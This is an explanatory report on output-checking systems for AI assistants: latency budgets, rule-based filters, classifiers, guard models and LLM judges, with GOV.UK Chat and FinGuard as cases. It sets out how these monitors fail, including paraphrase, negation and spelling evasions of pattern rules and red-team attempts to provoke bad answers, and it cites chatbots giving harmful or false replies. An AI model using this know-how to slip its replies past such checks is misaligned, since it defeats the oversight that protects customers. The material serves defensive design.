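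GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, is closer to a bank's assistant. It took 10.7 seconds on average to answer, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Users found this acceptable, which suggests that an extra second or two in a chat won't drive many customers away, but they were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers.

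### How much time the assistant uses first

Most voice assistants work in stages. One program detects that the caller has finished speaking, another transcribes her speech, a language model generates a reply, and a synthesiser turns the reply into sound. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a time budget for Hippocratic AI, whose software talks to patients by phone. The budget allows 150 to 300 ms for detecting the end of speech and transcribing it, about 500 ms for the model's first words, and 100 to 200 ms for the first sound. These add up to between 750 ms and one second, and the company aims to start speaking within about a second. That leaves a quarter of a second at most for a check, and any delay on the phone line reduces it further.

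Those are design targets, and measured delays are often much longer. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026), in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*, played the same recorded lines to three voice agents and timed the replies from the listener's end. The median wait was 2.4 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the agent, and one reply in 20 took more than about 4.6 seconds. Tool calls, such as a request to validate a price, added about a second. Without them, the medians were 1.8 to 2.1 seconds. The test left out the telephone network, which would have added more delay.

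In this test, the software frameworks that ran two of the agents also reported delays 9% and 22% shorter than the listener's actual wait, mostly because they left out the time the sound spent travelling. A bank that relied on such figures would overestimate the time it had for a check. In one of these agents, the program that detects the end of speech wrongly predicted that the caller had more to say in 31% of replies, and waited about 2.5 seconds instead of the usual 0.6. Fixing this error would save far more time than using a faster guard model.

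Speech-to-speech models, which take in sound and produce sound without separate stages, can be quicker. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of 12 voice systems, they took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds on average to reply when no tool call was involved, against 2.2 to 4.3 seconds for most systems with separate stages. A reply counts as late after 2.75 seconds, or 4 seconds with a tool call. These limits are deliberately lenient, but the staged systems were still late in 18% to 64% of turns.

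Speech-to-speech models are quicker than staged systems but harder to check. A staged system produces the text of its reply before speaking, so a check can test it, whereas a speech-to-speech model usually provides no text in advance. In *EVA-Bench*, the speech-to-speech systems also broke their instructions in 78% of conversations, compared with 53% for the staged systems, partly because the staged systems stalled more often and so had fewer chances to break them. For a regulated firm, the staged system's extra delay of about a second may be worth accepting.

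### Why speech is stricter

Chat software can hold back a whole reply while a check runs, showing the customer only a typing indicator. If the check finishes after the reply appears, the software can still replace the text, although the customer may already have read it. On the phone, once the assistant has said "You can withdraw early at no charge", the bank can only correct the statement aloud, and the customer may no longer be listening.

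In a voice system, the check has to finish before the caller hears the first sound, which is also when the caller notices silence most. Waiting for the complete reply would lengthen that silence, since a 200-token reply takes 4 seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second. Voice systems therefore usually start speaking when the first sentence is ready, so the check has only that sentence to assess.

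### How long each kind of check takes

Checking a reply for a text pattern, such as the words "guaranteed return", needs no model and should take an ordinary processor less than a millisecond for a reply of a few hundred words. Comparing a charge with the customer's account terms is just as quick once the terms are in memory, but fetching them from another system can take much longer.

The delay from a trained model depends mainly on how much text it generates, because each token takes another round of computation. *GLiGuard* (2026) uses a classifier that generates no text and scores several kinds of violation in a single pass. Simpler small classifiers convert the text into a list of numbers and then score the list. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the conversion took 35 of about 38 ms, so a faster scoring method would hardly reduce the delay.

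A guard model can also be quick if its output is short. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one in commercial use that outputs a single token, "allow" or "block". Its server keeps the processed instructions in memory, so each call processes only the new text. The target is for 90% of calls to take under 100 ms. To meet it, the system rejects any text above a certain length without running the model, which affects 2.1% of its traffic. At the invented bank, the same share would be 2,100 replies a day. Many of these would probably come from long conversations, where a personal recommendation is most likely to build up over several messages.

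Firms often want to record the reasons for a verdict. In *RealGuard* (2026), generating a written explanation added 218 to 245 ms. *Protect* (2025) avoids this delay by issuing the verdict first and logging the explanation afterwards, but this means the explanation cannot improve the verdict.

Letting a model reason before it decides takes much longer and doesn't always help. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard model that reasons first with one that outputs only a label. The label-only model was about 150 times faster and had a higher F1 score on replies. Both models were built for text and images and tested on general safety, so the result may not apply to questions such as whether a reply amounts to investment advice.

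An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to apply a policy. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) timed several judges on users' prompts. One that took 4 seconds had an F1 score of 0.871, only slightly higher than the 0.844 of one that took 1.5 seconds. The slowest took 5.9 seconds, although it was designed to be lightweight. A firm should therefore time the models it is considering instead of assuming that the smaller ones are quick.

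| Check | Measured delay | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Text pattern | Under 1 ms (estimate) | A few hundred words, ordinary processor |
| Small classifier | Median 41 ms; slowest 1% at least 326 ms | *Reflex-Guard*: prompts, one Nvidia T4 graphics processor |
| Guard model, verdict only | 29 to 68 ms | *RealGuard*: 1 to 8 billion parameters, about 15 output tokens |
| LLM judge | 1.5 to 5.9 s | *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*: commercial models, prompts |
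| Guard model that reasons first | About 10 s | *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*: data-centre graphics processor, about 238 output tokens |

The conditions differ too much for close comparisons of delay, but the large gaps are real. A bank's own delays may well be longer, because its checks often have to process account terms and earlier messages along with the reply.

### Running several checks

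A firm can run several checks in series (one after another) or in parallel (all at once). In series the delays add up, so five guard models that take 70 ms each add 350 ms. In parallel the customer waits only for the slowest check, so the same five models add 70 ms if the firm has enough hardware to run them together.

Delays vary, and the slowest of five checks often takes longer than a check usually does. Suppose each check overruns its time limit 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five finish in time is 0.99⁵, or about 95.1%, so about 4.9% of replies are late, or about 4,900 a day at the invented bank. To keep late replies to 1%, each check could overrun only about 0.2% of the time.

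The typical reply is slower too. If each of the five checks finishes within a given time for about 87% of replies, all five finish within that time for about half of replies, because 0.87⁵ is roughly 0.5. So the median wait for all five checks is close to the 87th percentile for a single check.

These sums assume that the checks slow down independently. If all five share one overloaded server, they will tend to be late together, and the share of late replies will be between 1% and 4.9%. The firm can measure that share by timing all five checks together on real traffic.

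A check on the customer's question can run while the model generates its reply, so it need not add to the wait. Some guard models can also check a reply as the model generates it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) timed one at 3.7 ms per decision, fast enough to keep up with the model. A slower check can run only on replies that a fast one has flagged, which keeps the average delay low but makes the flagged replies wait for both.

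### The GOV.UK Chat decision

The team behind GOV.UK Chat faced this choice in 2024 and published its reasoning. Testers who deliberately tried to provoke bad answers had found problems that the team did not think it could fix by changing the assistant's instructions. It therefore decided to check each answer after generation. *Output guardrails* (2024), its decision record of 9 July, compares three designs:

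- Several model calls, one for each rule. This would be transparent and flexible, but the team expected it to be slower, cost more, use more tokens and run into rate limits, the caps that a supplier sets on requests.
- One model call with all the rules in a single prompt. This would be faster and cheaper, but it would be harder to see why an answer failed, and the complex prompt might itself cause errors.
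- A model trained specially for the task. This promised accuracy, but it needed a large set of examples and would need retraining.

The team chose a single call to GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model. In its tests, the single call was accurate and used less time and fewer tokens than several calls. The team also had to meet a deadline for the start of a live pilot. The record doesn't include figures for the time or money saved, so other firms can't tell how large the advantage was. Several calls could also have run in parallel, which weakens the argument about speed. Rate limits are a stronger reason to use one call, because five calls per answer use up an allowance about five times as fast, whether they run in parallel or in sequence.

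The team acknowledged that it had dropped the specially trained model without a full comparison and had not yet measured false positives, which would block good answers. It accepted some missed bad answers because the pilot was closed to the general public, an argument that a bank serving all its customers could not use.

The service has since changed supplier but kept the basic design. By October 2025 it was using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and users received an answer only after it had passed the check, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record from DSIT, the government's technology department. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, last updated in April 2026, describes a model call that tests the answer against a numbered list of rules. The call returns either a pass or the numbers of the rules the answer broke, which keeps the output short and recovers some of the transparency the team had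 expected to lose. A separate check screens questions for attempts to manipulate the assistant.

GOV.UK Chat launched in the government's app on 14 May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). In earlier pilots, answers took an average of 10.7 seconds, which should include the check, since users saw nothing until it had finished. Government Digital Service aims by March 2027 to start showing each answer as soon as its first part is ready, but has warned that it will have to redesign some of its guardrails to do this.

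### A budget for one chat reply and one spoken reply

Suppose the invented bank wants a complete chat reply on the screen within 8 seconds, and the first word of a spoken reply within 2 seconds. The chat reply has 200 tokens and requires checking the customer's account. The spoken reply answers a general question, such as when a branch opens, from information already in the assistant's instructions. The model takes half a second to start and then generates 50 tokens a second. These figures are invented but consistent with the measurements above.

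| Step | Chat reply | Spoken reply |
|---|---|---|
| Network; for speech, also detecting the end of the question and transcribing it | 0.2 s | 0.8 s |
| Account lookup | 1.0 s | None |
| Generation | 4.5 s (200 tokens) | 0.9 s (first sentence, 20 tokens) |
| Speech synthesis | None | 0.15 s |
| Total before checks | 5.7 s | 1.85 s |
| Left for checks | 2.3 s | 0.15 s |

For the chat reply, the bank wants to compare any charges with the account terms, run a guard model and use an LLM judge to assess whether the reply amounts to advice. It limits these checks to 0.1, 0.3 and 2.0 seconds respectively. Running them in series could take up to 2.4 seconds, which is slightly too long, but running them in parallel takes at most 2.0 seconds, and the reply appears within 7.7 seconds. The judge has to be one of the faster models in the table, and the bank must decide whether to withhold or release a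 reply when the judge exceeds its time limit.

The spoken reply allows time for text-pattern checks and a guard model that usually takes about 70 ms, but not for an LLM judge. Even a small classifier would sometimes be late if its slowest 1% of verdicts took over 300 ms, as in *Reflex-Guard*.

If the caller asks about her own savings account, the lookup adds a second and the silence grows to almost 3 seconds before any check. The bank could play a recorded phrase during the silence, such as "Let me look at your account for you", which needs no check because staff have already approved it. The phrase lasts about 2 seconds, enough to cover the lookup and most of the generation. Checks could then take perhaps another second before the pause became awkward, but even the fastest judge in the table takes longer than that.

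## Filters built from written rules

A rule-based filter, such as a list of banned phrases or a comparison with an account record, usually takes less than a hundredth of the 0.15 seconds available for checking the invented bank's spoken replies. How well it works depends mostly on the kind of violation. Once software has found a charge in a reply, it can check the charge against the customer's terms almost perfectly, but a list of phrases is a poor way to recognise investment advice.

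### Word lists and patterns

With a word or phrase list, the software searches each reply for the listed entries and flags any reply that contains one. A bank might list "guaranteed return" and "risk-free". The first entry doesn't match "guarantees a return", so somebody has to add that too, then "guaranteed profit", and so on.

A regular expression is a pattern that describes many strings. The pattern `guarante\w* (a )?(return|profit)` matches any word that begins with "guarante", then an optional "a", then "return" or "profit". It covers all three phrases but misses "guaranteed 5% return" because of the figure in the middle. The bank could allow a few extra words there, but the pattern would then flag "Your savings are guaranteed, but returns on shares are not", a warning customers ought to see.

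Patterns work better on data with a fixed format. The pattern `(\d[ -]?){16}` matches 16 digits, each optionally followed by a space or hyphen, so it finds card numbers in their usual layouts but also 16-digit order numbers.

### Checksums and nearby words

A checksum is a piece of arithmetic that a valid number must satisfy. Card issuers set the last digit of each card number so that the whole number passes the Luhn test:

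1. Counting from the right, double the second digit, the fourth, the sixth and so on.
2. If a doubled digit is more than 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits, doubled or not. The total must be a multiple of 10.

The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which programmers use for testing, passes the checksum. The 4 doubles to 8, seven of the 1s double to 2s and add 14, and the other eight 1s add 8. The total is 30, a multiple of 10. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail. About one random number in ten passes, so the test should rule out roughly nine in ten order numbers. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stricter checksum, based on division by 97, which only about one random string in 97 passes.

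A number that fails a checksum can still reveal personal data. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector of personal data that reports these numbers and leaves checksums to a later step, partly so that firms can still review partially masked numbers. A language model may also miscopy one digit of another customer's card number, and a reply with the other 15 digits correct is still a leak. The bank could block numbers that pass the checksum and have staff review those that fail.

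A rule can also require a word that identifies the number, such as "passport", in the same text. Hsu and Berlin compared two sets of labels for one multilingual dataset. Where both sets marked a passport number, 88.1% of the texts contained a word for passport. For card numbers, only 29.3% contained a word that named the card, so requiring one would have missed about 70% of them. Requiring such a word is therefore reasonable for passport numbers, but checksums are better for card numbers.

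### Required wording

A check for a missing disclosure pairs a trigger that identifies the subject with the wording that subject requires. The bank's rule might be that any reply containing "loan" and "a month" must also match `\d+(\.\d+)?% APR`, which is a figure followed by "% APR" (annual percentage rate). "Your loan would cost £212 a month" would fail, but adding "at 7.9% APR" would make it pass. The rule only tests whether a rate is present, so it would also pass a wrong one.

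The trigger is the weaker part, because a reply can quote a loan without using either trigger phrase, as in "Twelve payments of £212 would clear it." Something the software already has, such as a tool call to the loan calculator, is a more reliable trigger. The software could then add the rate itself instead of relying on the model to include it.

### Comparison with the customer's record

To check an early-withdrawal charge, the software uses a pattern to find the figure before "days' interest" in the reply. It then looks up the charge in the terms of the customer's account and flags the reply if the two figures differ.

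Finding the figure is the hardest part. The pattern finds nothing in "three months' interest" or "You can withdraw early at no charge", and a rule that passes every reply without a figure would let the second one through. The bank should instead flag any reply about early withdrawal in which the software can't find a charge. The filter may then raise false alarms where it would have missed violations, but staff can see false alarms and fix them by adding the new wording. A trained model could extract the charge from looser wording and leave only the comparison to the rule, but the filter would then depend on that model as well.

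Filters can check personal data in a similar way. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a filter that removes personal data from text before a language model receives it. The filter takes the name of the person concerned from the firm's systems and searches the text for the full name and each part of it. An output check could instead look for details that don't match the records, flagging any email address, phone number or account number that appears neither on the verified customer's record nor on a list of the bank's own contact details. The bank would only have to decide which numbers this customer may see, not which numbers are sensitive.

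### Pre-approved answers

The strictest rule allows only text that staff have approved. The model picks an answer from a numbered list, and the software sends the stored text. Answers can have blanks that the software fills from the record, as in "Closing this account early costs [charge]". The model doesn't write any of the text, so it can't invent or misquote a charge.

A chatbot limited to approved answers can still pick the wrong one. Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot, sent an approved sentence of praise to a user who had just described hating their appearance. Approved answers also cover only the questions that staff foresaw. If they covered 80% of the invented bank's questions, 20,000 customers a day would still need a generated reply or help from staff.

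### What rules do well

A filter built from written rules always gives the same verdict for the same reply, record and rules, whereas checks that use trained models sometimes don't. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, sent each of 2,332 test messages three times to the same version of a commercial service that detects scams, bullying and similar harms. The service changed its decision at least once on 74 messages (3.2%). The share is probably lower on ordinary traffic because many of the test messages were deliberately hard, but a bank may still have to explain why one customer received an answer that another did not.

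Written rules make a filter's decisions easier to explain. The log can record which rule fired and which words triggered it, and a compliance officer who has never written software can judge whether the rule was sensible.

Written rules take little computing time to run. The patterns that Yashwant and colleagues tested took a median of 0.20 milliseconds to check a text of about 520 characters. At that speed, the invented bank could test a new rule on a month's replies, about three million of them, in ten minutes on a single processor. Before the rule affected any customer, the bank would see every past verdict it would have changed. Paying people to write and update the rules costs more than running them.

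### How rules fail

Suppose the bank flags the phrase "guaranteed return". A clinic's assistant is only allowed to handle administration, so the clinic flags "you have" followed by any medical condition on a list. These rules and the replies below are invented.

| Cause of failure | Bank | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Missed: "You can't lose money in this fund." | Missed: "That rash sounds like shingles." |
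| Negation | Wrongly flagged: "No share fund offers a guaranteed return." | Wrongly flagged: "I can't tell whether you have shingles." |
| Context | Wrongly flagged: "Fraudsters often promise a guaranteed return." | Wrongly flagged: "If you have shingles, please phone before you visit." |
| Spelling | Missed: "It's a guaranteed-return fund." | Missed: "You have anemia", when the list has "anaemia" |
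| Other languages | Missed: "gwarantowany zysk", Polish for "guaranteed profit" | Missed: "Usted tiene herpes zóster", Spanish for "You have shingles" |

Spelling is the easiest of these to fix. Language models seldom misspell words, but they vary hyphens and apostrophes and often bold words with asterisks, and any of these can stop a rule from matching. Software can strip out the formatting and convert everything to lower case before it applies the rules. The bank can also detect the language of each reply and withhold any in a language its rules don't cover.

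Negation is harder to handle, because every exception can let violations through. If the bank ignores "guaranteed return" whenever "no" comes earlier in the sentence, it will pass "There is no doubt that this fund offers a guaranteed return". A violation can also depend entirely on context. If a customer asks "Is the return guaranteed?" and the assistant replies "Yes, it is", the reply contains no phrase that a list could sensibly ban.

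Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications*, measured such failures in a pattern-based guard for a system that drafts answers to emails and other requests. On 29 labelled drafts, the guard had a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688, which correspond to catching 11 of 16 violations and wrongly blocking 4 of 13 acceptable drafts.

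Some of the errors came from careless patterns. The guard missed an IBAN in lower case and a card number with dots between the digits, but would have caught both if the text had been normalized first. It also mistook a 16-digit order reference for a card number, which a Luhn test would probably have prevented. Normalization would not have helped with "I assure you that you will be fully reimbursed", which the guard missed because the promise matched nothing on its list.

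Grynets and colleagues caution that the figures illustrate how the guard fails and do not estimate how often it would fail on real traffic. Ten of the drafts were clear violations and eight were clearly acceptable, but the researchers wrote the other 11 to defeat the guard's published patterns. If the guard judged the 18 clear cases correctly, it was wrong on nine of the 11 hard ones.

### Patterns against a trained model

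Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, ran a larger comparison that involved sorting 1,000 synthetic documents into seven categories, six sensitive or dangerous and one safe. A set of 48 patterns classified 52.7% of the documents correctly, compared with 95.0% for a language model that Dobrovolskyi trained for the task.

| Category | 48 patterns | Fine-tuned model |
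|---|---|---|
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | 84.0% | 96.0% |
| Safe documents | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| Personal data | 52.0% | 100.0% |
| Financial | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| Malicious | 38.0% | 95.3% |
| Medical | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| Confidential | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Of the six sensitive or dangerous categories, the patterns did best on credentials, many of which have a fixed format, but they also mistook sample keys in tutorials for real ones. The zero for medical documents is less informative than it looks, because the patterns Dobrovolskyi describes match things like card numbers and access keys, and none of his examples is medical. A list of drug names and diagnoses would surely have found some of the documents, though it would also have flagged harmless health leaflets.

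The test used documents, which usually contain more clues than a two-sentence chat reply, and it did not involve judging whether a document broke a firm's policy. The patterns took 0.2 milliseconds and the model took 4.4 seconds, almost twice the 2.3 seconds the invented bank has to check a chat reply.

### Finding personal data

Results for personal data range from nearly perfect to nearly useless, sometimes for the same tool. Yashwant and colleagues tested their filter on 100 synthetic CVs containing 900 pieces of personal data. Pattern matching and a search for the known person's name caught 800 of them. The other 100 were the names of referees, which were neither on record nor in a fixed format. Adding a small model that finds names raised the detection rate to 100% and the median time to 13 milliseconds. Presidio, an open-source Microsoft tool that combines patterns with such a model,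 also caught everything after the researchers added a few rules.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested Presidio on synthetic texts in 25 languages with 51 types of personal data, and Presidio did far worse than it had on the CVs. It found 23% of the items that appeared in full and 2% of those that appeared in part, such as the last four digits of an account number. It found 7% of items of the most sensitive types, including health and religion, and almost no items of many of the 51 types. Its F1 score was 0.195, against 0.636 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best language model in the test. The CVs were in English, shared one layout and contained mostly the types of data that the patterns covered.

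An overall score is a poor guide because accuracy varies by type of data, so a bank should look at the results for each type. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), Presidio found every email address without a false alarm. It also found every private date, but only 13% of the dates it flagged were private. A bank's replies are full of payment dates and deadlines, so a check that flagged every date would be unusable.

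Even a weak set of patterns can be useful for checking data that has already been masked. In *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking*, Acharya and Shrestha (2025) found that their patterns caught only about 13% of the personal data in a public dataset. But when they ran the patterns on the masked version, in which labels were supposed to have replaced all personal data, they found 1,150 items still visible, including 558 email addresses.

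### Finding a crisis

A keyword list can find mentions of suicide more precisely than a small language model. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, adapted existing lists to the way teenagers write. They tested the result on 171,468 pieces of text that 22 teenagers had typed on their phones. Only 0.44% of these were about suicide, close to the invented bank's base rate of 0.5%. The list had a recall of 86% and a precision of 57%. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had the same recall but a precision of 36%. The researchers had refined the list on similar text and had given the model just a few examples, so a newer or specially trained model might well do better than the list.

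By these figures, the list wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of unrelated entries, but these false alarms made up 43% of everything it flagged because so few entries were about suicide. In a group of younger children at lower risk, where 0.06% of entries were about suicide, the list's F1 score fell from 0.68 to 0.40.

Many mentions of suicide also do not signal a crisis. About a fifth of the suicide-related entries were jokes or exaggeration, such as "missed the bus kms", where "kms" stands for "kill myself". Only about 14.5% expressed the writer's own genuine, current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Lists also miss people in danger who express it through metaphor or subtle cues, as *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) points out. Some teenagers use substitutes such as "sewerslide" to avoid detection, so a list may become outdated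 within a year.

These messages came from people, not from an assistant. A clinic could check the patient's message against such a list and, if it matches, require the reply to include a crisis line number. If the patient was joking, the reply would usually just contain an unnecessary sentence. But even if the list worked as well as it did for Bloom and colleagues, it would miss about one message in seven.

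### Which bad replies rules can stop alone

Rules alone can handle only one of the five kinds of bad reply, missing disclosures, and only if the firm has a reliable way to tell when a disclosure is required. Rules can also stop most leaks of account numbers, email addresses and other data with a fixed format by comparing them with the customer's record. They can't reliably catch leaked names or remarks such as "your husband's test came back positive".

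Rules are enough to catch a false statement when the reply gives a figure or date in predictable wording and the firm's records hold the right answer. The Air Canada chatbot was wrong about when a passenger could apply for a refund. Checking a free-text statement like that generally requires a model to interpret it, even if the rest of the check uses formal logic.

Rules catch only the most blatant cases of forbidden advice and mishandled emergencies. They are still worth running because they cost almost nothing, but a firm should not count either risk as covered. The bank could prevent the assistant from composing advice by restricting it to approved answers whenever a customer asks about share funds. But the software would first have to recognise the subject, and a question such as "Where should I put my savings?" does not mention funds.

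## Filters built from trained models

Catching a reply such as "Someone in your position would do better in the share fund" requires a model that can assess the meaning of the whole sentence. Three common designs are small text classifiers, guard models and LLM judges. They differ in how much work a policy change creates, and how well they perform depends heavily on whether their training covered rules similar to the firm's.

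### Small text classifiers

A small text classifier takes the reply, and sometimes the customer's message, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of violation. A common type first converts the text into a list of numbers, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, which come out similar for texts with similar meanings. It then calculates:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

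Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Experts label perhaps a few thousand replies as violations or acceptable, and a program adjusts the weights until most violations score close to 1 and most other replies close to 0. If *z* is 2 for a new reply, the reply scores 0.88, and the check flags it if the threshold is lower.

The classifier learns the policy only through the labels on its training replies. Suppose a bank with permission to advise starts giving limited-scope advice when the FCA's new rules take effect in June 2027. Its experts would have to go back through the training replies, relabel the recommendations that the rules now allow, and retrain the classifier. The main expense would be the experts' time, since retraining a small model costs little.

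### Guard models

A guard model is usually a language model that a developer has fine-tuned (trained further) to classify text. Its prompt has a fixed layout. The prompt for FinGuard, a guard model for Chinese finance, contains the customer's message, the reply, a definition of each kind of violation, and an instruction to judge whether the reply is harmful under those definitions. FinGuard outputs "Safe" or "Unsafe", followed by the names of any violations.

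During fine-tuning, a program measures the model's error on each example as a loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct output. If the label is "Unsafe" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The program adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss over all the examples. To save computation, many developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter.

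A guard model tends to keep applying the categories it was trained on, even after a firm edits the definitions in the prompt. To change the policy, the firm will probably need to fine-tune the model again on new examples. A language model can write most of these, which saves money, but experts still have to check a sample.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge receives the policy as ordinary text, along with the conversation and the reply. The prompt determines its output, such as a verdict on each rule with a reason. The judge needs no training on the firm's policy, so a compliance officer can change a rule by editing a sentence. The firm then has to rerun the judge on its labelled test replies, because the edit may also affect verdicts on other rules.

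Some guard models now accept new policies as text too, but they don't always apply them. In *LPG* (2026), removing the rule that a text had broken changed the verdict of one such model, DynaGuard-8B, to safe in only 36% of cases. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model of this type, trained at the US bank Capital One, that gives a separate verdict on each rule in a list. The researchers trained it on several wordings of each rule so that it would learn to apply descriptions instead of a fixed set of categories. A second stage of training encouraged it to reason only when this helped, adding 1.5 points when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and subtracting 1.25 when it made a correct one wrong.

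On rules kept out of its training, the model had an F1 score (averaged over the two verdicts) of 0.866 without reasoning and 0.882 with it, but reasoning raised the average delay across all the tests from 2.6 to 11.6 seconds. In a third mode, the model reasons only about rules it predicts will be hard to apply. This mode also scored 0.882, with an average delay of 7.5 seconds. Even the fastest mode would exceed the invented bank's 2.0-second limit for its judge. The results also may not carry over to a bank's own policy, because the tests used users' messages instead of replies, and language models had written the rules.

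More reasoning can make verdicts worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which also takes a policy as text, had an average F1 of 0.905 in the same comparison at its lowest reasoning setting. At the highest setting, it scored 0.820 and took 63 seconds.

### General guard models on financial content

Most downloadable guard models cover general harms such as violence, hate and crime. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four of them at the financial data company Bloomberg. Testers had tried to provoke bad answers from financial question-answering systems in four exercises. Trained annotators labelled 7,340 of the outputs and found 772 violations. The researchers ran each guard model twice, first with its own categories and then with Bloomberg's financial categories added to the prompt. They measured false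 positives on 649 ordinary business questions.

| Guard model | Recall on outputs, own categories | Recall on outputs, financial categories added | False-positive rate, own categories | False-positive rate, financial categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 1% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 12% | 13% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Aegis (Nvidia) | 11% | 12% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
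| ShieldGemma (Google) | 2% | 25% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

Adding the policy to the prompt substantially changed the results only for ShieldGemma, which then flagged a third of the ordinary questions. If it flagged acceptable replies at the same rate, the hypothetical bank would withhold about 32,600 of them a day.

These recall figures cover more than financial rules, since 394 of the violating outputs fell under prompt injection and jailbreaking (attempts to trick the system). However, the results on users' questions, which Gehrmann and colleagues broke down by category, support the same conclusion. The testers asked 930 questions that sought investment advice or help with trades, such as "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks large US companies). Using their own categories, the four models caught between 0% and 32% of these questions.

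Some guard models look much better in *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 guard models and moderation services on synthetic statements, requests and conversations in eight fields. On finance, F1 ranged from zero, for systems including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and OpenAI's older text moderation service, to 0.904 for IBM's Granite Guardian 3B. The financial items concerned fraud, disinformation, insider trading and money laundering. Much of this is ordinary crime, which general guard models are meant to catch.

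Even the best-scoring model, Granite Guardian 3B, would make many errors at the invented bank. Its recall was 86%, and since about half of the test items were violations, its F1 implies a false-positive rate of roughly 4%. At those rates, it would catch 430 of the bank's 500 daily violations and wrongly flag about 4,200 acceptable replies a day.

### FinGuard

If general training is the problem, the obvious remedy is to train on the regulations themselves. Dou and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba Cloud, did this for Chinese finance in May 2026. They built their training data in four steps:

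1. A large language model extracted prohibited behaviour from 3,120 public documents by Chinese financial regulators, and software grouped similar items. Three senior experts revised the groups into 11 categories with 35 subcategories, such as misleading marketing and abusive debt collection.
2. The language model wrote questions that sought help with each kind of violation, then disguised many of them as routine business. It also wrote lawful counterparts. For example, "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated financial statements".
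3. A range of models answered the questions, including four from which somebody had removed the safety training. This produced about 1.4 million usable replies.
4. Several models voted on whether each reply was a violation.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 496,000 of these examples. They then used self-play, in which one model takes two roles. As a generator it writes a question that is meant to be lawful or unlawful, and as a guard it classifies the question eight times. The guard earns a point for each correct verdict. The generator earns most when the guard is right half the time:

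reward = exp(−(*s* − 0.5)² / 2σ²)

Here *s* is the share of correct verdicts and σ is 0.25. The generator scores 1 point when four of the guard's eight verdicts are correct, 0.61 when six are correct and 0.32 when seven are correct. The program discards questions that the guard always gets right, because they are too easy, and questions that it always gets wrong, because they may not match their intended label. The guard is therefore trained on questions near the limit of its ability.

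For the test, three financial experts checked the labels of 1,050 question-and-reply pairs that the researchers had kept out of training. The experts initially agreed on 86.9% of the pairs. After discussion, they changed 108 labels and dropped 30 pairs they could not settle, leaving 1,020.

| Model | F1 on replies |
|---|---|
| FinGuard | 0.854 |
| FinGuard before self-play | 0.847 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, strict setting | 0.735 |
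| GPT-5.1 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.641 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 0.289 |
| Qwen3-8B, FinGuard's starting point | 0.229 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, loose setting | 0.194 |

Nearly all of FinGuard's improvement over its starting point came from fine-tuning. Self-play raised F1 from 0.841 to 0.902 on questions but added only 0.007 on replies, because the researchers applied it only to questions. The best general guard model, Qwen3Guard, outscored GPT-5.1 in its strict setting, which also counts content it labels controversial as unsafe. It did not do so in its loose setting, so a firm that tried only that setting would have rejected a fairly good model.

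FinGuard's training and test data came from the same process, which gave it an advantage over its rivals. The experts started from labels that models had already assigned, which makes agreement easier. All the questions and replies are synthetic and in Chinese, and reflect one country's rules at one time. Only 115 of the 1,020 pairs concern consumer rights, the category closest to what a retail bank's assistant is likely to get wrong.

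The mix of questions is a bigger difference between the test and a bank's traffic. A safe question drew an unlawful answer in about 30 pairs (2.9%). The test contains 315 unlawful answers in all, so roughly nine in ten of them responded to an improper question. At a bank, most customers ask ordinary questions, and most violations are likely to be answers to those. FinGuard could miss many of the 30 unlawful answers to safe questions without much effect on its F1.

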